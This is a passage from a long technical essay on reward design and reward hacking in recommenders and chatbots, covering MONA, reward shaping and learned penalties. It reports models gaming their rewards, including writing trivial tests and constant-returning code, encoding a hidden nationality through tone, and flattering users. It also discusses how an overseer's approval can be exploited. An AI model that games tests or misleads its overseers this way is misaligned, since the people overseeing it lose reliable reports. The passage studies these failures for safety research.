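| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of 0, the learner should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means the later reward has influenced the learner.

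Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Many learners now sacrificed immediate reward for later reward, although the researchers had changed neither the reward nor the discount factor. This happened more with large populations and short intervals between selections.

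Krueger and colleagues suggested two mechanisms and tested each separately. One is that the outer loop works over a longer span than the learners do, so a learner that prepares for the next step collects the benefit before the next selection. With a different outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only when the intervals were longer than one step.

The other mechanism is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time, so it tends to be in the better row of the table. A steady defector earns 0.5 once and −0.5 from then on, while a steady cooperator earns 0. Selection can therefore favour cooperators even if it is based on the reward from only one step.

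This correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, the method from the news simulation, with a discount factor of 0. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and this failure persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. The setup was contrived, because they started the learner with an invented memory of a bad experience with defecting. Without that memory, it always ended up defecting.

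The learner in this test can't see its previous move, so it keeps one average reward for each action, and that average depends on its recent actions. A recommender with no record of how many provoking videos a user has seen has a similar problem. If it starts out showing these videos throughout ten-turn conversations, it will measure a click rate of 66% for them, compared with 50% for useful items. Even myopic training will then keep it showing provoking videos.

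People can also act as the outer loop. Suppose a company trains several recommenders on the next click, runs each for a month, and keeps the one with the most clicks. That choice also rewards long-run effects, including any that come from changing the users. With a few candidates, the selection pressure is probably weak, since the failures in the tests occurred mainly with large populations.

### Why rotation worked in the tests but not with an audience

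The researchers' remedy is *context swapping*. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop compares the learners' scores.

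In both tests, rotation brought the long-run behaviour close to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

Short-sighted training didn't avoid the problem in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender sees each user's type and predicts which article that user will choose. Showing a topic makes that type of user more interested in it, and users visit more often if the top article interests them. Some drift is therefore certain, and the experiment tests whether an outer loop increases it.

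With 20 learners and selection on accuracy every ten steps, predictions improved faster, but users' interests also drifted sooner and further. The audience narrowed faster too, typically to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. To check whether better predictions alone explained these changes, Krueger and colleagues compared learners with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, learners trained with selection caused more drift than those trained without it, but below 60% they caused less. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

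Rotating the recommenders among copies of this audience didn't noticeably reduce the drift. In the tests, the copies always worked the same way, so any learner could take over any copy. The simulated audiences started out the same but diverged, and once one prefers sport and another politics, the best recommendation for one is wrong for the other. Krueger and colleagues give this as the reason the method doesn't suit the simulation. Without the outer loop, rotation mainly made it harder for the recommenders to learn. Real groups of users differ from the start, so a company that rotated its recommenders would probably have the same problem.

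### Getting foresight from an overseer

A short horizon also removes the reason to ask useful questions. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which Farquhar and colleagues tested on the grid with the camera, is meant to keep the short horizon and get foresight from another source.

Ordinary training maximises the expected return, and myopic training keeps only its first term, the immediate reward r(s_t, a). MONA adds a second reward to that term:

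$$r(s_t,a)+r^{A}(s_t,a)$$

The added term is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer, which may be a person or another model, makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In the earlier example with UNICORN's rewards, a myopic recommender didn't ask a question because suggesting items brought 0.165 more immediate reward on average. If an overseer rates the question about 0.17 higher than the suggestion, MONA will train the system to ask. The overseer wouldn't give a third provoking video a similar boost unless they thought it would benefit the user.

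Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about approval. If approval equals the later reward expected under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal over the full horizon. If approval equals the later reward expected when a human expert takes over, the trained system does at least as well as that expert. This is because at every step the system picks the action that would be best if the expert took every later action, and the expert's own choice is always available.

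Both results measure success by the reward in use. An overseer who estimates later clicks instead of later usefulness would therefore approve of actions that hook the user, and MONA would pass that error on to the system being trained.

Another theorem covers what the system has an incentive to control, using a causal diagram like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans drew for recommenders. A system has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. Ordinary training counts all later rewards, so the path from the provoking video through the user's interest in the quarrel to a later click gives the system a control incentive over that interest. Similar paths run through every later state.

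Under MONA, that later click isn't used to train the earlier action, so the path doesn't end in a reward that matters for that training. The system has a control incentive over only the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval. It can still gain by making the overseer think well of a bad action.

The theorem takes the training objective as given. If developers trained several systems with MONA and kept the one with the highest total reward, this selection would reintroduce an incentive to increase later rewards, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

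### Writing your own exam

In one of the MONA experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, solved programming problems in two steps. In the first step, it wrote ten tests, and a second copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second step, it wrote the program, and its reward was the share of those tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

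Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. After about 500 training steps, it answered a list-sorting problem with ten copies of one test, in which the list was already sorted, and a program that returned the list unchanged. A real sorting program would have passed the same ten tests, but it would have lost 0.016 for being eight characters longer. Later in training, the model often repeated one test and wrote a program that returned a constant.

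With MONA, the reward for passing the tests no longer influenced how the model wrote the tests, but the scoring was otherwise identical. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached the higher reward, but MONA produced better programs, judged by tests the model never saw. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. This makes the set-up somewhat artificial, but it was the same for both methods.

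In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) raised a good objection with Lindner, one of the researchers: if the first step rewards only correctness, the model could write ten easy tests and should score as well as it would with ten thorough ones. Lindner replied that nothing in the training would push the model towards easy tests. He also thought that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the gain from preparing a hack, but it doesn't penalise the preparation. It works best when the preparation looks at least a little worse to the overseer than honest work.

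### Training on the grid with the camera

The camera experiment allows longer plans, of up to 50 steps on a four-by-four grid. Farquhar and colleagues derived the approval from a policy that already did the task properly, pushing in one box and stopping. The approval was therefore based on the right answer, which few real overseers know.

They also trained a neural network on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data they released. After ordinary training, the network blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes 91.5% of the time, and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

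Approval may work only by steering the network away from the hack early on, so that the network never tries it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the hack in about as many steps as it had taken to teach the task from scratch. This supports their view that MONA changes what training rewards, not only what the network tries.

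Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task, though they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval. In another variant, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the hack appeared. A safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the shortest hack takes, which designers usually don't know.

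### When approval follows results

Short-sighted training can still produce reward hacking if the overseer improves its guesses by checking how things turned out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a third setting, where a model summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the summary. Ordinary training had led the model to convey the nationality in disguise, while MONA had not. The researchers then had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The hack returned even though the training was still myopic. The model learned to write more warmly or coldly depending on nationality, and the tone swayed the decision.

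A recommender's designers could easily make the same mistake. Suppose they train an approval model on old logs to predict which replies lead to more clicks later in the session. If hooked users clicked more in those logs, the model will give higher approval scores to replies that hook people.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval. The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out plans that they couldn't carry out. The researchers usually prefer that overseers judge how useful the action looks, assuming that the system will continue the task. A better forecaster, such as a prediction market, allows more ambitious plans, but traders might predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack. Simulating the rest of the task and rating the result provides even less protection. If the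 overseer runs the whole task and feeds back the final reward, none of MONA's protection remains.

Heath tried to replace the all-knowing overseer of the camera grid with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether a move belongs to the intended behaviour and the other whether it belongs to the hack, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval.

| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
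|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, original data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

As Heath points out, the last row is weak evidence about safety, because a network that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. He trained this network for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might bring back the intended behaviour, the hack or both. MONA's published success on this grid still depends on an overseer that had access to the answer.

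### Tricks that fit into one step

Short-sighted training doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected output. The per-character penalty, not MONA, discouraged this. Sycophancy in a single reply is another one-step hack.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) suggests that much of the trouble with chatbots doesn't depend on a long horizon. The researchers trained a chatbot on single replies and then on whole conversations with a simulated user, with a reward model scoring each reply. In both cases the scores kept rising while performance on a separate benchmark first improved and then fell. The chatbot also used some of the same tricks in both, such as stacking several questions in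 one reply or offering the user a list of options. Since these tricks raise scores even without a long horizon, shortening the horizon wouldn't remove them.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are at least easier to catch, because a system has fewer ways to mislead its overseer in a single step and less chance to reach situations the overseer doesn't understand. This depends on the size of the step, which they advise keeping small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and well below the size the system would need to do serious harm.

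For a recommender, a step could be one turn or one visit. If a step were a whole visit, the system could learn without an overseer to ask questions, and it would gain nothing from changing what the user wants next week. But the two-item recommender needs only seven turns to gain from provoking a new user, so it could still carry out that whole strategy within a long visit.

### Can the overseer's imagination be hacked?

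An overseer who judges an action by imagining its consequences can imagine them wrongly. Filan raises a case from the AI researcher Richard Ngo in which an AI system is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, pictures the finished book selling well and approves, without noticing that it would sell well because it is clever propaganda. The training is myopic, but it still rewards the first step of a long manipulation.

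Filan thinks an overseer is safe if they foresee nothing, because they give preparation for the hack no special approval, or if they foresee everything, because they can then see the hack. The danger comes from overseers who can foresee the good result but not the bad way of reaching it. Lindner accepted that a policy exploiting such an overseer could be optimal under MONA, but he thought that training was unlikely to find it and that few overseers would be so good at predicting results while missing how they came about.

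Such overseers may be less rare in the business of keeping people's attention. An experienced editor can often tell that a series will keep viewers coming back without knowing whether they will return out of enjoyment or irritation. Asking the editor whether viewers will be glad they watched would help, but that is harder to predict.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, accepts that a highly powerful agent could exploit approval. It recommends myopic training, alongside better oversight, to reduce the scope for such failures.

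### What a short horizon costs

Short-sighted training does more harm when more of the benefit of good behaviour comes late. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) gives an example with agents that use a computer's command line. "Horizon" there means the length of the training examples, not the discount factor. Short examples often end before the agent has to check its work, recover from an error or change its approach, and agents trained on them gave up too early. Agents trained on the longest examples kept going when there was nothing left to do. Examples of intermediate length worked better than either.

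Approval can make up for a short horizon only to the extent that the overseer can foresee an action's later effects. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

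Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. He recalls that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and he thinks people could appreciate many of the other surprises from Go programs by looking ten moves ahead. He suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner expects myopically trained systems to perform well above human level in some areas, because people can recognise a good research proposal they would never have thought of. Neither had experimental evidence on how large the loss would be.

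In Go, the reward is exactly right, so a strategy that earns it wins even if nobody understands why. When the reward is clicks, a surprising strategy may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the proxy, and the score looks the same in both cases. Short-sighted training's loss of unforeseen strategies is therefore easier to accept when the reward is clicks than in Go.

Lengthening an agent's horizon does not trade safety smoothly for performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible return, 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A slightly longer horizon can lead an agent to make a choice that looks good in the medium term but is terrible after that. A system with a short horizon can also stumble on the first step of a longer hack if that step is rewarded immediately, though the researchers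 consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such hacks.

The 2025 MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems. It argues that the harm they can do is limited, and that developers can still notice bad behaviour and correct the reward. It makes an exception where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable and developers don't trust their monitoring to catch them. Developers of recommenders may have reason to distrust their monitoring sooner than the paper's examples suggest, because a click log looks much the same whether the system found a taste the user already had or created a new one.

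## What can reward shaping and penalties repair?

Designers who want to keep a long horizon can add rewards and penalties along the way. These serve two purposes. Some help the system learn its existing objective by rewarding progress before the final result comes in. Others change the objective because the existing reward encourages behaviour that nobody wants. Confusing the two causes problems. A bonus meant only to guide learning can become the thing the system pursues, and a bonus designed to leave the objective unchanged can't fix a flawed objective.

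### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

Suppose the film recommender earns a reward only when the user accepts a film. Questions earn nothing by themselves, so the system may need thousands of conversations to discover that they help. Its designers could speed this up by giving each state a number called its *potential*, Φ(s), which estimates how promising the state is. They then pay a bonus for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

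$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a conversation that runs from state s₀ to state s_N:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state is added when the system arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels out of the return. Only the terms for the first and last states remain, and the system has no influence on the first state. If the potential is zero wherever a conversation ends, the last state's term is zero, and every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). In a conversation with no fixed end, the term for the latest state shrinks towards zero if the discount factor is below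 1 and the potential is bounded. All policies therefore keep their order, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

In the earlier example with UNICORN's rewards, asking a question raised the chance of a successful suggestion from 0.2 to 0.6, but its immediate reward was −0.045, compared with 0.12 for suggesting items. If the potential is the chance that the next suggestion succeeds, and we ignore discounting, asking earns a bonus of 0.4, the increase in potential, for a total of 0.355. Suggesting items earns 0.08 on average, because a success ends the conversation and shaping then subtracts the potential of 0.2. Asking now has the higher immediate reward. The bonus doesn't make asking more valuable over the whole conversation, since shaping subtracts the 0.6 once the user accepts a film.

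Klassen (2016) points out in a talk on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the best potential is the highest return the system can still earn from each state. Each action's immediate reward then reflects its later effects. Designers don't know these returns, but a rough estimate is still safe. Klassen describes a grid world from the original paper in which each step subtracts one point and moves go in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. The potential used there is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

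For a learner that keeps a table of value estimates and chooses actions in one of the usual ways, the potential-based shaping bonus has the same effect as starting each estimate at Φ(s). The bonus therefore supplies a first guess, which experience then corrects. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews this result and many later ones.

### Where the guarantee stops

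It is easy to overlook the condition that the potential must be zero when the conversation ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With the shaping bonus, entering them is worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ respectively, where γ is the discount factor, so the system prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops prevents this. That includes runs that stop only because they reach a limit on turns, though the same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another run.

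In the two-item example, a designer might give a potential of 1 to any user who has watched three provoking videos, reasoning that such users are highly engaged. If the designer forgets to reset the potential at the end, the provoking policy keeps an extra point. With no discounting, it would then earn the most from four turns on, instead of from seven.

Designers also often learn the potential during training, so it keeps changing. Bahrpeyma explains that the terms still cancel if each bonus uses the old state's potential as it was when the system left that state, and the new state's potential as it was when the system arrived. The terms don't cancel if a system learns from stored conversations and updates only one of these two values.

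Rewarding progress without penalising its reversal can teach a system the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The bicycle went round in circles near the starting point, collecting the bonus each time it headed towards the goal.

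Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions. The bicycle loses 1 point per step, gains a bonus of 3 for each step forward, and gains 100 for reaching the goal. It therefore gains 1 point overall by stepping forward and then back, and can repeat this indefinitely. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 at each position toward the goal, the bicycle loses 3 more points on the step back, and the round trip loses 2 points overall.

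A fixed bonus for each question has the same flaw. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer runs or a delayed ending. UNICORN's reward has a mild form of this flaw. The system receives 0.01 when the user says yes to an attribute, and at a discount factor of 0.999, delaying a certain success by one turn reduces the return by only 0.001. So if the system already knows which dress the user wants, it can increase its return by first asking about a colour it is sure the user will confirm. Fourteen such questions followed by the dress would return about 1.125, compared with 1 for showing the dress straight away. The system is seldom so sure, and the gain is small, so training may never find this strategy. A bonus based on how much the answer improves the next suggestion would avoid the problem, because the potential doesn't rise when the answer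 adds nothing.

### The same guarantee protects a bad reward

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it can neither introduce a wrong best policy nor correct one. If the reward is a point per click, the provoking policy scores higher beyond six turns with or without the shaping bonus. Shaping is therefore one of the few changes to a reward that are unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but the shaped reward is only as good as the original.

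Shaping can even make the wrong policy easier to find. For example, in a ten-turn conversation with the two-item recommender, the potential could be the largest expected number of remaining clicks, which is 6.6 at the start.

| First item | Expected clicks now | Most clicks expected later | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.5 | 5.7 | −0.4 |
| Provoking | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0 |

The bonus makes the first provoking video look better immediately. Without it, a recommender that seldom tried provoking items would rarely show four in one conversation. The bonus removes the partial protection this provided. Designers who built their potential function from a forecast of later clicks would get values close to those in this table.

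### How large does a penalty have to be?

Correcting the objective requires a reward that does change the best policy. The simplest correction in the two-item example is to subtract a penalty c each time the system shows a provoking item. Over T turns, the provoking policy then earns 0.3 + 0.9(T − 3) − cT, and the useful policy still earns 0.5T. The useful policy comes out ahead when

$$c > 0.4-\frac{2.4}{T}$$

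Mixing the two kinds of item doesn't change this threshold. The next table shows what happens if the designers test ten-turn conversations, find they need more than 0.16, and choose 0.2 to be safe.

| Turns | Penalty needed (more than) | Useful policy | Provoking policy with a penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.06 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
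| 50 | 0.35 | 25.0 | 32.6 |

The penalty works in every conversation the designers tried, but it fails once a conversation reaches thirteen turns. A longer conversation has more profitable turns to make up for the three unrewarding ones, so the penalty has to be larger. A company that raises its limit on turns, or starts counting later visits, would therefore need to recalculate its penalties.

A penalty above 0.4 works at any length, because a hooked user's click rate is 0.4 higher for provoking items than for useful ones. Users who arrive already hooked require the same penalty, even in a conversation of one turn. But the penalty doesn't make the reward accurate. The user loses a point with each provoking click, while the system still records a small positive reward. The penalty only makes that reward smaller than the reward from useful items.

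This assumes that the designers can recognise provoking items. Suppose they use a classifier that catches 70% of provoking items and wrongly flags 10% of useful ones. If its mistakes are random, they can compensate by raising the penalty above about 0.67, but mistakes are rarely random. If the classifier always misses provoking jokes, the recommender can switch to those, and no penalty is large enough to stop it. The prosecutor in Wei and colleagues' experiments could have exploited a similar blind spot, because a single judge model decided which tactics lost it points.

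### Letting a model write the penalties

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, by Baldo and colleagues, presents Dynalize, a method for chatbots that learn from a reward model trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. A language model looks for the chatbot's bad habits as training proceeds, so designers don't have to list them all beforehand.

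Every five training steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent replies along with their scores. It looks for flaws in replies that scored above average for their prompt, since training reinforces those. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and only if it finds the flaw in replies to at least two prompts. A smaller model checks every reply against the whole list, and the reply's reward becomes

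$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties it triggers})$$

where r_RM is the reward model's score. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled replies trigger it.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In one, it wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. In the other, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences. They measured real quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

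| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark, steps 150–200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Training with penalties gave lower reward-model scores but better benchmark results in both tasks. Stopping the ordinary runs at their best points, a simpler remedy, would have closed two thirds of the final benchmark gap for counselling and about 60% for stories. However, finding those points requires a trustworthy benchmark, and Dynalize still ended higher.

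GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. As a check, two other models rated the same counselling conversations, and their ratings showed gaps of 0.46 and 0.64, compared with 0.45 in the original ratings. The benchmark's patients are also language models, so the result still depends on how well such models judge a counsellor.

The penalties show in detail what the reward model had encouraged. By the end of ordinary training, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. Nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of story-writing notes naming the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

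Dynalize found 20 penalties for counselling, including penalties for asking several questions at once, lecturing the patient about brain science and telling patients what they had just realised about themselves. More than 90% of replies from the ordinary run showed at least one of the penalised habits. That run averaged over four per reply, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training.

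Dynalize can respond only to behaviour that has already appeared in the model's replies. For example, opening a single reply with "Okay" is harmless, but it became a problem because most replies opened that way. The habit grew as quickly under Dynalize as in ordinary training until a penalty for it took effect.

Baldo and colleagues found the same hacking when they trained the counsellor on whole conversations. The counsellor wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and its reward was the average of their scores. There was good reason to hope this would reduce the hacking, because the reward model receives the earlier replies and could mark down a repeated "Okay". Adding the penalties kept the benchmark score high here too.

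The counsellor also developed new habits in the conversations, such as giving unearned praise and routinely asking "anything else?" at the end. So a longer horizon did not fix a reward that favoured the wrong replies. The experiment gives no evidence that four replies were worse than one, or that the counsellor learned to prepare the patient for later gains.

The researchers also tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 new comparisons to the original 30,000. In each new comparison, the better reply showed none of the listed habits and the worse one showed at least one. The retrained model was about as accurate as before on test comparisons (78.6%, up from 78.5%). Training on it led to the same rise and fall, mostly with different bad habits. One new habit, nearly the opposite of padding, was to reply with a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", that closed the conversation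 without any warmth.

For a recommender, the main obstacle is that Dynalize's instructions require each penalty to describe a flaw that a judge can see in one reply and the conversation before it. This works for stacked questions but not for a slow change in what a user wants, because each item may look reasonable while the harm comes from the sequence. The model that writes the penalties would need to read whole histories and have some way to distinguish a user the system has hooked from one who has found a new interest.

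### Which turn deserves the credit?

Extra rewards can also help with long conversations. If a 20-turn conversation ends well and training gives it a single score, that score reinforces the useless turns along with the helpful ones. Some designers solve this *credit assignment* problem by scoring each turn.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, do this for chatbots that comfort people in distress. A judge model tracks three of the simulated user's needs: to feel understood, to receive emotional support and to get help in moving forward. These form a point in space, and the user is fully supported when the point reaches zero on all three scales. If φ is the distance still to go, the reward for a turn is

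$$r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t$$

so a turn earns whatever progress it makes. Half of each turn's training signal comes from this immediate reward and half from the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, both after rescaling. The method thus gives credit for a remark that helps only later.

The comparison with ordinary training is fairly well controlled because the baseline used the same per-turn rewards but added them into a single score for the whole conversation. The table shows results on EMPA, a benchmark for emotional support.

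| Model | Before training | One score per conversation | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

The reward takes its form from potential-based shaping and keeps one of its advantages. If a chatbot gained points for every improvement and lost none for setbacks, it could raise its score by repeatedly upsetting the user and then offering comfort. Here, upsetting the user loses as many points as comforting them gains. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the user's net improvement over the conversation, so the chatbot can't gain more by keeping the user talking after they feel better. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.95, the terms no longer cancel exactly, but the remainder only favours helping sooner. A film recommender could similarly gain points for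 getting closer to a film the user wants, and no more once the user has found it.

However, the theorem about best policies doesn't apply to MICA. In the theorem, the bonus is added to a task reward that stays in place. In MICA, the judge's assessment of progress is the whole reward, so a chatbot that learns to look supportive to the judge scores just as well as one that helps. Replacing the judge with either of two other language models changed the benchmark scores by at most 2.7 points, which suggests that the results don't depend on one model's quirks, though all three judges could share a blind spot. The researchers name the need for such frequent feedback as the method's main limitation, since real users rarely provide it.

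Combining rewards on different scales can also make one of them ineffective. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent for the Chinese company Meituan. The agent earns or loses points on each turn for repetition, length and tone, and earns points at the end for making a sale and following the rules. Suppose the final reward typically varies by 10 points between conversations and the reward for a turn by 0.5. If training adds the two and rescales the total, the turn's contribution is only about a twentieth as large as the final reward's, and the agent hardly learns to stop repeating itself. The researchers' method, DuCA, rescales the two signals separately before combining them.

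With simulated customers, DuCA made a sale in 24.4% of conversations, compared with 22.9% for the strongest standard method, and repetition between turns fell from 15.3% to 2.7%. Separate rescaling doesn't explain most of the extra sales, since the system still sold in 24.1% of conversations without it. Removing it had a larger effect on rule-following, where the score dropped from 66.7 to 64.1. Training on single turns lowered sales to 21.6%, which is some evidence that selling depends on planning over the whole conversation.

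Better credit assignment makes the agent better at earning its reward, including any part that is wrong. A sale counts the same whether the customer needed the product or gave in to pressure, unless the pressure breaks a rule. Yang and colleagues also count a lower "identity detection rate" as an improvement. If, as the name suggests, this measures how often customers realise they are talking to a machine, the evaluation favours agents that hide it.

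The realism of the simulated customers is also open to doubt. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the simulator scored 4.897 for realism and similar qualities, slightly above the 4.885 for human experts. Since GPT-4.1 didn't rate real people above the simulator, its scores are unlikely to show where the simulator fails to imitate them.

### Learning the reward from whole histories

Recommenders face the credit problem over weeks. If someone starts opening a video app more often, nobody can say which video was responsible. Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, an early attempt to get round this with data from the video company Kuaishou, don't ask anyone to say. A "teacher", who can be a person or a program, compares two histories of recommendations and behaviour and picks the better one. A network then learns a reward for each step such that the preferred history tends to have the higher total.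 If r̂ is the learned reward and A and B are the two histories, the model's probability that the teacher prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\sum_A \hat r}}{e^{\sum_A \hat r}+e^{\sum_B \hat r}}$$

Training adjusts r̂ until these probabilities match the teacher's choices, and the recommender then learns from r̂. Designers no longer have to guess weights the way Zou and colleagues did when they valued a quick return at 0.005 of a click. The recommender also gets feedback at every step, which is much easier to learn from than a single number at the end of a session.

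The weakness is that the teacher still prefers engagement. Xue and colleagues' standard example compares a user whose visits and viewing increase over time with one whose activity declines or hardly changes. They take the increase as a sign that the user is satisfied, so the teacher prefers the first user and the method learns to produce engagement more efficiently.

In the two-item example, this rule could be even worse than counting clicks. A user who sees only useful items clicks half the time throughout. A user who sees only provoking items hardly clicks for three turns and then clicks nearly every time. Over five turns the useful policy gets more clicks, 2.5 against 2.1, but a teacher who looks for rising activity would choose the history with the provoking items.

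The same method could learn from answers to a different question, such as which user the system served better. To answer that, a person reading the two histories would need to know why the second user started clicking, which a record of recommendations and clicks doesn't show.

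## Can a reward distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence on users?

Every recommender changes its users a little, and some of the changes are welcome. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian or bisexual characters.

Engagement scores do not directly reward or penalize changes in users' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged. A reward that discourages harmful influence needs some standard for distinguishing it from acceptable influence.

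### Predicting where a recommender will take people

The 2022 method starts by forecasting, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users. It represents each item as a list of numbers x and a user's preferences as a list u of the same length. The dot product x·u measures how much the user values the item.

Nobody can observe a user's preferences, u, so the researchers train a neural network to estimate them from logs of what earlier recommenders offered and what people chose. They feed this estimate into a *choice model*, a fixed formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item offered. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they run it on a simulated user. The recommender offers a list, the choice model selects an item, the network updates its estimate of the preferences,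 and the recommender offers the next list.

The researchers choose some *safe shifts*, ways for preferences to develop that they trust not to be especially harmful, and measure how far a recommender departs from them, rather than trying to define a bad change. In one safe shift, the user's initial preferences stay the same. The other is the drift that would occur if the user saw random recommendations. These are a rough substitute for the ideal baseline, which is how preferences would drift if the user could look through everything available without anyone selecting for them.

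The distance from a safe shift is

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t\cdot u_t - x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big]$$

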